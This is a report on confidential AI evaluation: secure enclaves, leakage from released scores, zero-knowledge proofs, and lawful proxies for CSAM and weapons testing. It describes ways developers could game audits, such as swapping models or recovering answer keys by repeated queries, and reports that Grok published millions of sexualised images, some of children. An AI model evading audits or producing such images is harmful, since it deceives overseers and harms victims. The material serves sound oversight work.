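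A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The auditor can send test questions to the enclave, the developer can send the model's weights, and only an agreed result comes out.

### An enclave audit step by step

1. The two sides agree on the code that will ask the questions and score the answers, and on who will receive the result. Each can give the other a mock model or mock questions to develop against.
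2. One side rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. The chip creates a new key, which the cloud company cannot read, and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, then signs the hashes with a key that only a genuine chip has. This signed statement is called remote attestation. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to.
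4. If the hashes match, the auditor sends the questions and the developer sends the weights, both encrypted so that only this enclave can unlock them.
5. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test.
6. The enclave releases the agreed result and nothing else.
7. The enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key, which makes anything left in memory unreadable.

A hash is useful only if people know which software it represents. Trask and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the source code so that anyone can compile it and get exactly the same hash. A single honest person who gets a different hash can then expose a substitution.

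The two sides may also want to hide some of their code from each other. PySyft is a program for managing these audits, made by the non-profit OpenMined. It lets each side redact parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave. An auditor can then approve code without reading all of it.

| Who | What the enclave protects | What they must still trust |
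|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The questions | The chipmaker, the approved software, and the developer's choice of model |
| Developer | The weights | The chipmaker, the approved software, and the limits on what the results can contain |
| Public | The link between a score and a particular model and test | The quality of the questions and scoring, and the developer's word that customers get the same model |

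Everyone has to trust the chipmaker, which issues the certificates behind the attestation and writes low-level software that outsiders cannot inspect. Trask and colleagues say that a cloud company would have to collude with the chipmaker to break the enclave's guarantees. Their claim assumes that the chip and the approved software have no serious flaws.

### From public stand-ins to Gemini

In 2024 OpenMined tried an enclave audit with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that the test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's own, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of AISI's confidential questions. With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which the transfer and computation took 1 minute and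 11 seconds. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a job and run it in an enclave, but because the model and data were public, it did not show that either would trust the enclave with a real secret.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues measured the cost of a similar design in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They ran a small Llama 3.1 model, compressed to fit in memory, in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor (GPU), which large models normally run on. They used 500 prompts from each of three standard tests of general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

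| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) | Tokens per second | Accuracy on knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in an enclave, no GPU | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model, no enclave, no GPU | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Less compressed model on a GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger machine. Most of the remaining overhead came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the total at 21.7 times the cost of using a GPU, but their own prices give about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the set-up with neither an enclave nor a GPU. They expect a GPU that supports enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

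In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first enclave audits in which both sides had real secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave that included an NVIDIA GPU. The prompts, which no model had processed before, came from a reserve set belonging to MLCommons, an industry consortium, and covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts.

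According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot therefore provides evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety.

Trask and colleagues admit several shortcomings in the AVERI test. Removing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect or restrict everything that ran. Outsiders also could not reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

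These are serious weaknesses because Google owned both the model and the machines. Enclaves are supposed to protect customers from the cloud company, but here the cloud company itself wanted to do well on the test. Isaac and colleagues say that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The evidence better supports the weaker claim that the prompts were very unlikely to enter Google's training data by accident. Using another company's cloud and an independent attestation service would protect an auditor better, but Google would then have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre.

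Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5%, which is NVIDIA's general figure for its hardware, not a measurement from the pilot. They say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. That may not hold for the largest models, which need many chips working together. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal secrets. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that confidential evaluation needed to become much more efficient before it would be practical for frontier models.

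Both sides may find it simpler to trust a government laboratory. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests submitted models on submitted datasets in an isolated environment, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. A government host could also have legal authority and cleared staff, which an enclave cannot provide. The options are compatible, and NIST is separately working with OpenMined to run evaluations using PySyft.

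### How much a score reveals

Even a perfect enclave reveals some information through the results it releases. Suppose a test has 200 questions, each marked right or wrong, and the enclave releases only the total number right. That total has 201 possible values, from 0 to 200, so it reveals at most log₂(201), or about 7.7 bits, while the full list of marks could reveal 200 bits. A single total usually reveals little about any one question, although a score of 0 or 200 reveals every mark.

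Repeated runs are riskier. A developer that can choose which questions to count could ask for the total on all 200 questions, then on the first 199. If the total falls from 120 to 119, the model got the last question right. By dropping one question at a time, the developer could learn all 200 marks in 200 runs. Choosing the subsets more efficiently would take fewer runs, but guaranteeing the full list would still take at least 27, because 200 right-or-wrong marks require 200 bits and 26 totals contain at most 199.

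In a multiple-choice test, a dishonest developer could use the marks to recover the answer key. It could submit a fake model that always answers "A", and each correct mark would reveal a question whose answer is A. The auditor can prevent this by making the developer commit to one model before the first run.

Information can also leak to the auditor, whose scoring code could hide pieces of the weights in the result. A whole number from 0 to 200 can hide very little, but a 15-digit score could carry about 50 bits. The two sides should therefore agree on the exact format of the result.

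A query limit is the simplest protection. The auditor might allow one run of the full test for each version of a model, or a few runs on fixed groups of questions that do not overlap. A minimum group size is not enough, because comparing the results for 200 questions with the results for 199 of them can reveal the result for the remaining question. The limit also has to cover everyone who receives results, because two recipients could combine theirs. An enclave that deletes everything keeps no record of earlier runs, so somebody must keep a tamper-proof count of them outside it. Schnabl and colleagues' design publishes each result in a public log, which could serve this purpose.

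The enclave can also add random noise to each total before releasing it. Suppose the noise follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 5, which typically moves the total by several questions. Changing one mark changes the true total by 1 and the probability of any particular published total by a factor of at most e^(1/5), or about 1.22. This kind of guarantee is called differential privacy. The developer could no longer tell from one pair of runs whether the model got the 200th question right.

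Averaging over many runs could still remove most of the fresh noise. The difference between two noisy totals has a standard deviation of 10 questions, so about 400 pairs of runs would reduce the uncertainty to half a question, which is enough for a good guess. Adding noise therefore still requires a query limit. Noise also makes the audit less precise. In one total, it has a standard deviation of about seven questions, or 3.5 percentage points on a 200-question test, which could push a model's score across a danger threshold. On a test of 2,000 questions, the same noise would be only 0.35 points. Weapons tests that experts write by hand are often small, so a strict query limit is usually the better choice for them.

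### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it. A developer could use one to prove that a secret model scores 120 out of 200 on a given test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) lists three requirements: an honest proof always passes, nobody can pass without valid evidence, and the person checking learns only that the statement is true. Because the guarantee is mathematical, neither side has to trust a chipmaker.

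*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) applied this idea to training data in a protocol called ZkAudit. The developer first publishes hashes of its dataset and weights, which commit it to both without revealing them. It then proves that it produced those weights by honestly training a model of a known design on that dataset. Finally, it runs the computation the auditor requested and proves that the result is correct for the same data and weights.

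ZkAudit could help with the completeness problem, because a developer could not train a model on a dirty dataset and then present proofs about a clean one. But it does not protect against data that someone poisoned beforehand, and it reveals the model's architecture. The auditor must also check that the model the developer's customers use matches the published hash.

For hazardous material, a bigger drawback of zero-knowledge proofs is that the developer runs the computation. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes the standard form, in which the test is part of the public statement and only the model stays secret. An auditor would have to give the developer the weapons questions, and a hotline would have to give it the hash list. An enclave can keep both the model and the test secret, so it is better for hazardous tests. Zero-knowledge proofs suit claims that the auditor can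 check with a harmless program, such as that the developer applied a published filter to its data.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require. Schnabl and colleagues describe zero-knowledge checks of a model's answers as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave, and proving that training was done honestly is harder still because it involves so many steps. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that later work such as Kaizen makes it more practical to combine proofs across those steps, but still describes such systems as prototypes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls the proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters.

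*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose evidence others may want to recheck later, and enclaves where the parties are willing to trust the hardware. Auditors of large language models currently have little choice of method.

### What can still go wrong

Researchers have broken enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues list side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from patterns in how the machine behaves, attacks that interfere with the enclave, and attacks that cause the processor to mislocate data in memory. Once a flaw becomes known, attestation lets an auditor refuse machines running the vulnerable software. Refusing them does not help if somebody has already copied the test questions, and questions about weapons may stay dangerous for decades.

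Running the same audit on chips from two manufacturers would give more confidence in the score, because an attacker would have to fake both results. But it would make the secrets less safe, because either chip could leak them. For a hazardous test set, one well-chosen machine is probably better.

Attestation also cannot show that the code scores answers properly. In the *Attestable Audits* experiment, the model's accuracy was 51.4% when the software counted answers it could not read as wrong, and 57.4% when it ignored them. Either rule could be reasonable for a knowledge test, but on a weapons test, counting unreadable answers as wrong could make a dangerous model look safe. Before the real test, the auditor should run the code on harmless sample answers with known scores, including badly formatted ones.

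A developer could also load a safer model than the one it sells. The attestation records a hash of the tested weights, but the auditor still has to check that they match the model customers use. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in an enclave too, so that users can check that its model is the audited one. If the audit uses a compressed copy, the enclave can prove which model the copy came from, but not that the two behave the same on dangerous questions. Similarly, the developer may have trained on different files from the dataset it submits for audit.

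A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but an expert may have to judge whether a long answer about a pathogen is correct and useful. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded Gemini's answers themselves, so any hazardous text in them left the enclave. An auditor could instead run a second model inside the enclave to grade everything, then have a cleared expert check a random sample in a supervised room. The expert would see much less of the hazardous text, and the auditor could estimate how often the grading model was wrong.

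### Encrypted images are still illegal to hold

Encryption can solve most of the problem for a weapons test that is lawful to own, but not for CSAM. Section 2256 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code counts stored data as a visual depiction if it is "capable of conversion into a visual image". Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978 has a similar rule for photographs. An encrypted picture easily fits both definitions if its holder also has the key.

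It is less clear whether someone who stores an encrypted abuse image without the key possesses it. A cloud company that stores one unknowingly could argue that it did not knowingly possess it. An auditor who arranged for the image to be there would have a much weaker argument, even if they could never open it. The developer that encrypted and sent the file might also face a charge of distributing it. The enclave has to decrypt the image to analyse it, so an unencrypted copy exists for a while inside a machine that somebody owns, and deleting that copy afterwards does not undo any offence.

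Congress treats encryption as an extra safeguard for people who already have permission, such as NCMEC's vendors under the REPORT Act. British ministers could similarly make enclaves a condition of authorisation for testers under section 111.

Without such permission, the safest approach is to keep the images out of the enclave. The developer could send the enclave hashes of its training files, a hotline could send its hash list, and the enclave would release only the number of matches. Neither would see the other's hashes. If the audit needs the images themselves, the police or a hotline should own the enclave.

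## Testing outputs that may not lawfully be generated

An enclave can hide files that already exist, but an auditor testing whether a model can produce CSAM has a different problem, because the illegal image does not exist until the test succeeds. Red teamers ordinarily keep each failure as evidence, but here the evidence would be an abuse image that the tester helped to make. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that prompting a model for CSAM technically means requesting its production and then possessing it (Hendrix, 2026, *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*).

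A US tester who generates an illegal image would not gain a defence by deleting it immediately. According to the Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from an industry group, companies must report illegal material found in red teaming to NCMEC or the relevant authority. A developer's staff could therefore put the company in breach of that duty if they delete the image without reporting it.

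A tester can also generate an illegal image by accident, since models sometimes produce explicit material that nobody asked for. The Tech Coalition advises companies to set up a reporting procedure before they start testing. It has also written a standard template for reporting AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC, which companies can use to explain that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. An outside auditor should settle beforehand who would make this report, and should never copy the image to document the finding.

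### Lawful substitutes

In its guide, the Tech Coalition recommends "lawful proxies or adjacent scenarios" where direct testing is illegal, and wants child-safety and legal experts to help choose them. It acknowledges that the legal limits reduce what testing can reveal. It does not name particular proxies or say how well proxies predict the real risk.

The simplest substitute is to test the components separately. An auditor can check whether a model produces realistic children in everyday scenes, and whether it produces adult sexual content. A model that does both may be able to produce CSAM, but these tests do not show whether it will. The test for adult sexual content needs care because the model may depict someone who looks younger than 18.

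A proxy test uses a harmless pair of concepts to check whether a model can combine concepts. It reveals little about the safeguards, because a service that blocks every request for CSAM may still draw the harmless pair. To test the safeguards, an auditor can send prompts to the filter with the image generator switched off and count how many the filter blocks. This shows how well the filter works, but not what the model would have drawn if a prompt had got through. Sending the prompts could still count as a criminal attempt in the United States, but a tester who had disconnected the generator would at least have a good argument that no image could have resulted.

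In any test, the number of failures means little without the number of attempts. The Tech Coalition gives the example of 500 harmful outputs, which would be half of 1,000 attempts but only 0.005% of 10 million. It also warns that skilled people probing by hand find new weaknesses but don't produce representative statistics. Both points are fair, although technology companies have an obvious interest in discouraging headlines about raw counts. An auditor should ask for the prompts and the total number of attempts along with the failures.

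### Stopping before the image is complete

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. An auditor could in principle examine the model's internal activity partway through, without producing the finished picture. Kale and colleagues list this "image-free auditing" as a research direction and cite *What Lurks Within* (2025) as an example. That paper examines whether a model that somebody has modified and shared online can generate a given concept, such as a celebrity or a company logo. Sites that host shared models currently rely heavily on uploaders to tag their own models, and uploaders may leave out anything incriminating.

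An internal signal can be misleading, as *What Remains After Concept Erasure* (2026) found with models that developers had altered to suppress a concept. After verifying that the suppression worked, the researchers measured the models' internal responses while the models removed noise. Some of the outputs in which a detector recognised the concept contained only its textures or parts. An auditor can check the detector against the finished picture when the concept is lawful, but would have to rely on the detector alone when the concept is CSAM.

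Building the detector is also difficult. Kale and colleagues note that most methods for finding concepts inside a model require researchers to generate or view examples, and that nobody has explored using these methods to audit a model for CSAM. Stopping generation early may not be lawful either, because a half-finished picture might count as convertible data under US law if the same model could finish it.

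### Blonde hair and eyeglasses

Proxy tests have produced better evidence so far. Kale and colleagues tested whether a model could combine two features that had only appeared separately in its training data. They trained small diffusion-type models on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits, using 4,000 pictures of blonde people without eyeglasses and between 64 and 4,000 pictures of people with eyeglasses who were not blonde. No training picture showed both features, yet the models generated blonde people with eyeglasses.

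With 750 eyeglasses pictures, about 0.1% of the outputs showed the combination, and with 1,000, 1.5% did. These figures measure propensity, meaning how often the combination appears when nobody specifically steers the model towards it.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced blonde hair with black hair and measured capability, using a sampling method designed to bring out the combination. The models combined the features in 9% of outputs after training on only 64 eyeglasses pictures, and in 27% after training on 250. The two experiments are not a clean comparison because the hair colour changed along with the method, but the gap is probably too large for hair colour to explain. An auditor who uses only neutral prompts could therefore report a rate near zero for a model that an offender could easily steer.

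The experiment shows that concept fusion can happen without a single combined example, but the thresholds of 750 and 1,000 pictures may not apply to commercial models. The models tested were small, and their portraits were only 128 pixels square. Hair and eyeglasses also occupy different parts of a portrait, which may make them unusually easy to combine.

### Removing children from the training data

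Some child-safety organisations recommend that developers keep images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, so that a model cannot combine the two. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, using a child wearing glasses as a proxy for the unlawful output. They chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether they look like a child.

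The researchers compared more than 20 automated ways of detecting children in pictures. The best one found 94% of the pictures of children in a sample of CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures, but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. They applied it to about 2.3 million pictures from CC3M and 34 million from LAION-Face, a collection of pictures of faces, where it found only 87% of the pictures of children. They then trained image models with the Stable Diffusion design on the filtered and unfiltered versions, and asked people recruited online how confident they were that each output showed a child wearing glasses.

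If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^n. Creţu and colleagues reported the smallest n that brings this chance to 95%.

| Model and prompts | Attempts needed, CC3M | Attempts needed, LAION-Face | Average apparent age, CC3M | Average apparent age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, prompts written by the researchers | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
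| Filtered, same kind of prompts | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, automatically improved prompts | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then trained further on child images | One more than baseline | Same as baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

After the filter had removed an estimated 94% of the child images from CC3M, 12 attempts were enough to generate a child in glasses, which implies a success rate of between 22% and 24% per attempt. The filter did make the children in the outputs look seven or eight years older, and it made the raters much less confident that they were seeing a child in glasses. Some of the successes may have been borderline cases, since it is hard to tell a 15-year-old from a young adult.

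Creţu and colleagues attribute the lower numbers for LAION-Face to its size, and expect filtering to work even less well on the billions of pictures behind commercial models. They may be right, but the filter also missed twice as large a share of the children in LAION-Face, which consists of faces, so the type of picture may matter too. Either way, the number of missed images is worrying. If 7% of a billion pictures show children, the same share as in CC3M, a filter that catches 94% of those pictures still misses more than four million. An auditor should therefore ask how many images of children remain as well as what percentage the developer removed.

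The researchers also looked at perfect filtering. They took an existing Stable Diffusion model and a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training, so the training data could not have included pictures of it. Prompting never produced the character. After they trained the model further on pictures of the character, one researcher counted 87 of 100 outputs that showed it wearing glasses.

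Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to models that stay on the developer's servers and none to models that people can download and alter. The evidence on downloadable models is strong, at least for the designs they tested. The conclusion about hosted models concerns filtering alone, and a hosted service usually has prompt filters and account monitoring too.

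### From the proxy to the real risk

Creţu and colleagues say they cannot confirm that glasses are a good stand-in. Their images mostly show faces, and any bodies are clothed, whereas abuse images may show no face. The real combination might be harder for a large model to generate than the proxy, or easier if the model's training data contained CSAM. A model trained on very little adult sexual content might also pass the real test but fail the proxy, because glasses are common in training images.

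Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent proxy trials on a model and sees no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the largest rate p still reasonably compatible with this result. It solves (1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.1%. This bound applies only to the kind of proxy prompts the auditor sampled. It doesn't cover proxy prompts written by someone more inventive, or the rate at which the model would produce CSAM.

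The trials also have to be independent. If the auditor wrote 30 prompts and ran each 100 times, the auditor would learn a lot about those 30 prompts and much less about others. The scoring has to be reliable too, because if the software that checks the outputs misses one failure in five, the bound rises to about 0.125%. Even a 0.1% failure rate is not especially reassuring for a crime that people attempt repeatedly, because someone who made 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

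Somebody with legal authority, such as the police or a future authorised tester in Britain, would have to run both the proxy and the real test on the same models to find out how well the proxy predicts the real risk. The tester would need a range of models, including some that readily produce CSAM, and should fix the proxy prompts before seeing any real results. If the proxy ranked the models in nearly the same order as the real test, auditors could use it with some confidence on similar models. The tester could publish the comparison without releasing any prompts or images.

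Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The closest evidence in this field is discouraging, since the Brazilian room classifier did clearly worse on police images than on the public photographs used in their place. Even a good match would go out of date when developers changed their designs or safeguards, so the tester would have to repeat the comparison.

Until then, auditors can make a proxy test more convincing by including a model that should fail it, as Creţu and colleagues did with their unfiltered models. If that model passes, the test is too weak to show anything. Using several unrelated proxies would also help, because a developer could train a model to avoid one familiar combination. A bad proxy result is generally more informative than a good one. Creţu and colleagues similarly argue that counting attempts can show that a defence is inadequate but may never show that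 it is sufficient.

### Measuring what Grok had already published

In January 2026, outsiders measured a model's harmful outputs without prompting it. Users of the social network X could ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. From late December, many users asked it to undress women and children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine.

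The European non-profit AI Forensics, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and The New York Times each analysed large collections of these images. Paul Bouchaud did the analysis for AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed* (2026). CCDH drew its sample from the images that Grok had posted publicly, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026).

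| Study | Images | Selection | Classification | Finding on children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | Partial collection with no filter for content | Google's Gemini, with manual checks | 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of about 4.6 million | AI-assisted | 101 sexualised images |
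| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Images posted by Grok | Two AI models, with manual checks | No separate estimate |

CCDH had the best sample for estimating a total. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 images, or 65% of its sample, as sexualised and scaled this up to about three million. Scaling up the 101 images of children gives more than 23,000. Sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain by several thousand in either direction, and mistakes about age could matter more. The Times estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. This percentage is not directly comparable with CCDH's, which also covers men and children.

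Bouchaud reported that 2% of the images, or about 400, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. A later brief, AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), explains that these people were "not necessarily in minimal attire", so the figure is not a count of sexualised children. The 30 images in the table came from a manual search of that 2%, so the search would have missed any child whom Gemini classified as over 18. Bouchaud also checked 100 images by hand to confirm the figures for clothing, but a sample of that size would contain only about two apparent minors, too few to show how well Gemini estimated their ages.

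CCDH's rate for children was more than three times as high as Bouchaud's. The dates differ, and CCDH used a broader definition, which included sexual positions as well as underwear and swimwear. Neither used the legal definition of CSAM, so neither total is a count of illegal images.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that its analysts found images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum and considered them criminal under UK law. The foundation linked the images to Grok partly through users' boasts, and said only that they appeared to come from the tool. It also had no sample from which to estimate how common such images were.

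An auditor who collects published images still possesses them, even without having generated them. A picture of a child in a bikini may fall outside the US definition of CSAM, but an auditor who downloads 20,000 unfiltered images cannot know in advance whether any fall within it. Sending the images to a commercial classifier could also count as distribution if any are illegal. Bouchaud documented the worst outputs and withheld them from publication. AI Forensics later examined about 2,000 user conversations with Grok, found material that appeared to show minors, and flagged it to French regulators and Point de Contact, an organisation that handles reports of CSAM. An auditor repeating this work would do better to collect only the addresses of posts and let a hotline open the suspicious ones.

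These studies show that Grok, as X ran it, published sexualised images on a very large scale. They provide much less evidence about the underlying model, because the share of sexualised images depends on what users request. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), found that prolific posters accounted for a substantial part of the abuse on 7 January. According to The Independent, CCDH did not examine the prompts or original pictures, so it could not tell how many images were edits of real photographs.

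Refusals are missing from the image samples too. Reuters came closer to measuring them. According to Hendrix, it counted 102 requests to put people in bikinis during ten minutes on X and found that Grok complied with about one in five. Ten minutes is too short to give a reliable rate, but counting requests can at least show how often the safeguards worked.

By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%, according to AI Forensics. X had restricted image generation to paying users in the meantime, so the fall could reflect better safeguards, different users or both. It does not show that the model could no longer produce such images, and users could still generate sexual content in private through Grok's separate app and website. Posts can also disappear before anyone samples them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3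 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

xAI could fill many of these gaps from its own logs. An auditor could ask for a random sample of image requests, including private and refused ones, with the outcome of each and the version of the safeguards then in use. A hotline could classify any suspected CSAM, and the auditor could calculate refusal rates for similar requests before and after each change.

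## Access to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber material

In the United States, an auditor who asks a chatbot how to make a biological weapon and gets a correct answer has usually broken no law. Much of that answer is likely to be in journals and textbooks that anyone may own. CSAM is different because possessing it is illegal whatever the auditor plans to do with it. Auditors can often test models with real questions about weapons and cyber material instead of substitutes, and the main difficulty is deciding who may read the answers.

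The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. An audit can add to this risk even if it uses only public facts. Collecting scattered facts in one file saves an attacker from searching for them, and a reference answer shows which ones are correct. Publishing this material makes it available to everyone. Even a finding published without it can be hazardous, because readers who learn that a named model gives excellent advice on a particular step of an attack know which model to try.

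Cyber tests carry another risk when the model runs as an agent, meaning that it uses software tools to act on its own. It can then do real damage during the test, not just describe how to do it.

### Which laws bind a private auditor

American law mostly punishes people who share weapons information for a bad purpose. For example, teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction is a federal crime if the teacher intends the student to use it in a violent crime or knows that the student plans to, and neither is true of an honest auditor.

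Nuclear weapons are an exception because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about designing, making and using them, and about producing the nuclear material they need, unless the government has declassified it. The government has long treated this "Restricted Data" as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out alone. A model's answer could presumably count too, so an auditor who got an accurate weapon design out of a chatbot might not be allowed to show it to a colleague. It is unclear how far the rule binds private people. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before an appeal court ruled.

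The American government can classify other kinds of information only if it owns, produces or controls them, so an auditor's own chemistry questions do not become classified just because they are alarming. An auditor who accepts classified information from an agency takes on legal duties, and one who publishes defence secrets that somebody else leaked could also commit an offence. Before a private auditor can see classified information, an agency has to sponsor them for a clearance, agree that they need the particular information, and approve the rooms and computers they will use.

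US export controls cover unpublished technical information as well as goods. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Permanent residents are exempt, and published information is generally outside the rules. An audit team that includes foreign nationals may therefore need a licence before some members can see a developer's confidential test.

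In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 is closer to the CSAM offences. It is a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online, and prosecutors do not have to prove a terrorist purpose. The maximum sentence is 15 years. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act's examples include academic research and journalism but not auditing. The list is not exhaustive, and once a defendant produces some evidence of an excuse, prosecutors have to disprove it. An auditor should write down the purpose of a test before starting. Authorisation under section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act would not help, because that section does not list terrorism offences.

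| Rule | Does it bind a private auditor? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| US Restricted Data | Probably, even for material that the auditor or a model produces | An Energy Department clearance and an approved site |
| Other US classified information | Mainly after the auditor receives it from the government | A clearance that an agency sponsors |
| US export controls | Yes, for controlled information that is not public | An export licence, or a team without foreign nationals |
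| UK Terrorism Act, section 58 | Yes | A reasonable excuse, since no licence exists |
| UK Official Secrets Act 1989 | Mainly officials and contractors, but also outsiders who pass on certain secrets | Official permission to receive and disclose the information |
| Computer misuse laws in both countries | Yes | Permission from the owner of every system that the test touches |

### Government institutes

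A government institute can employ people with security clearances and show them intelligence that a private auditor would never receive. As AISI pointed out in 2024, state evaluators can use such intelligence to design tests of national security risks. They can also consult specialists elsewhere in government. When AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing models' hacking ability, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

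One government may give little weight to another's clearance. In September 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to give new models to AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published, but AISI's director did confirm that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. AISI has no legal power to make companies share models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

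The dispute seems to have eased. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". An auditor whose team or government is foreign should plan for losing access partway through an audit.

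### Withheld and filtered questions

Private test developers can rarely rely on clearances, so they restrict access to the questions. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. A description and the results are public, but only selected organisations can get the full question set. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

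Outsiders can interpret the model's score by comparing it with the experts' score, without reading the questions. This comparison does not show that the reference answers are right, or that someone who could pass the test could make a weapon. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which a written test cannot measure.

The 2024 Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) was filtered before publication to remove material judged too sensitive. Its 3,668 published multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity cover knowledge close to the dangerous parts of these fields, but not the dangerous parts themselves.

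WMDP is a public proxy test, so anyone can rerun it and look for mistakes. But a high score only shows that the model has relevant background knowledge, and a low score may only show that the developer trained the model to forget the publicly listed topics. A public test is useful for comparing results between laboratories, but a secret one is better for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Auditors who can run both should do so, and should investigate any model that does much worse on the public test.

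### Grading biological data by risk

Many biological AI models process genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that these models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. Auditors cannot test refusals as they would with a chatbot, so the developer's controls on access and training data matter more.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for deciding which data to restrict. The levels sort data by what a model could learn from it. They are separate from the biosafety levels used for laboratories.

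| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data, which would stay unrestricted |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| BDL-2 | Properties such as host range in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals |
| BDL-3 | Properties such as transmissibility in virus families likely to infect humans |
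| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known natural forms |

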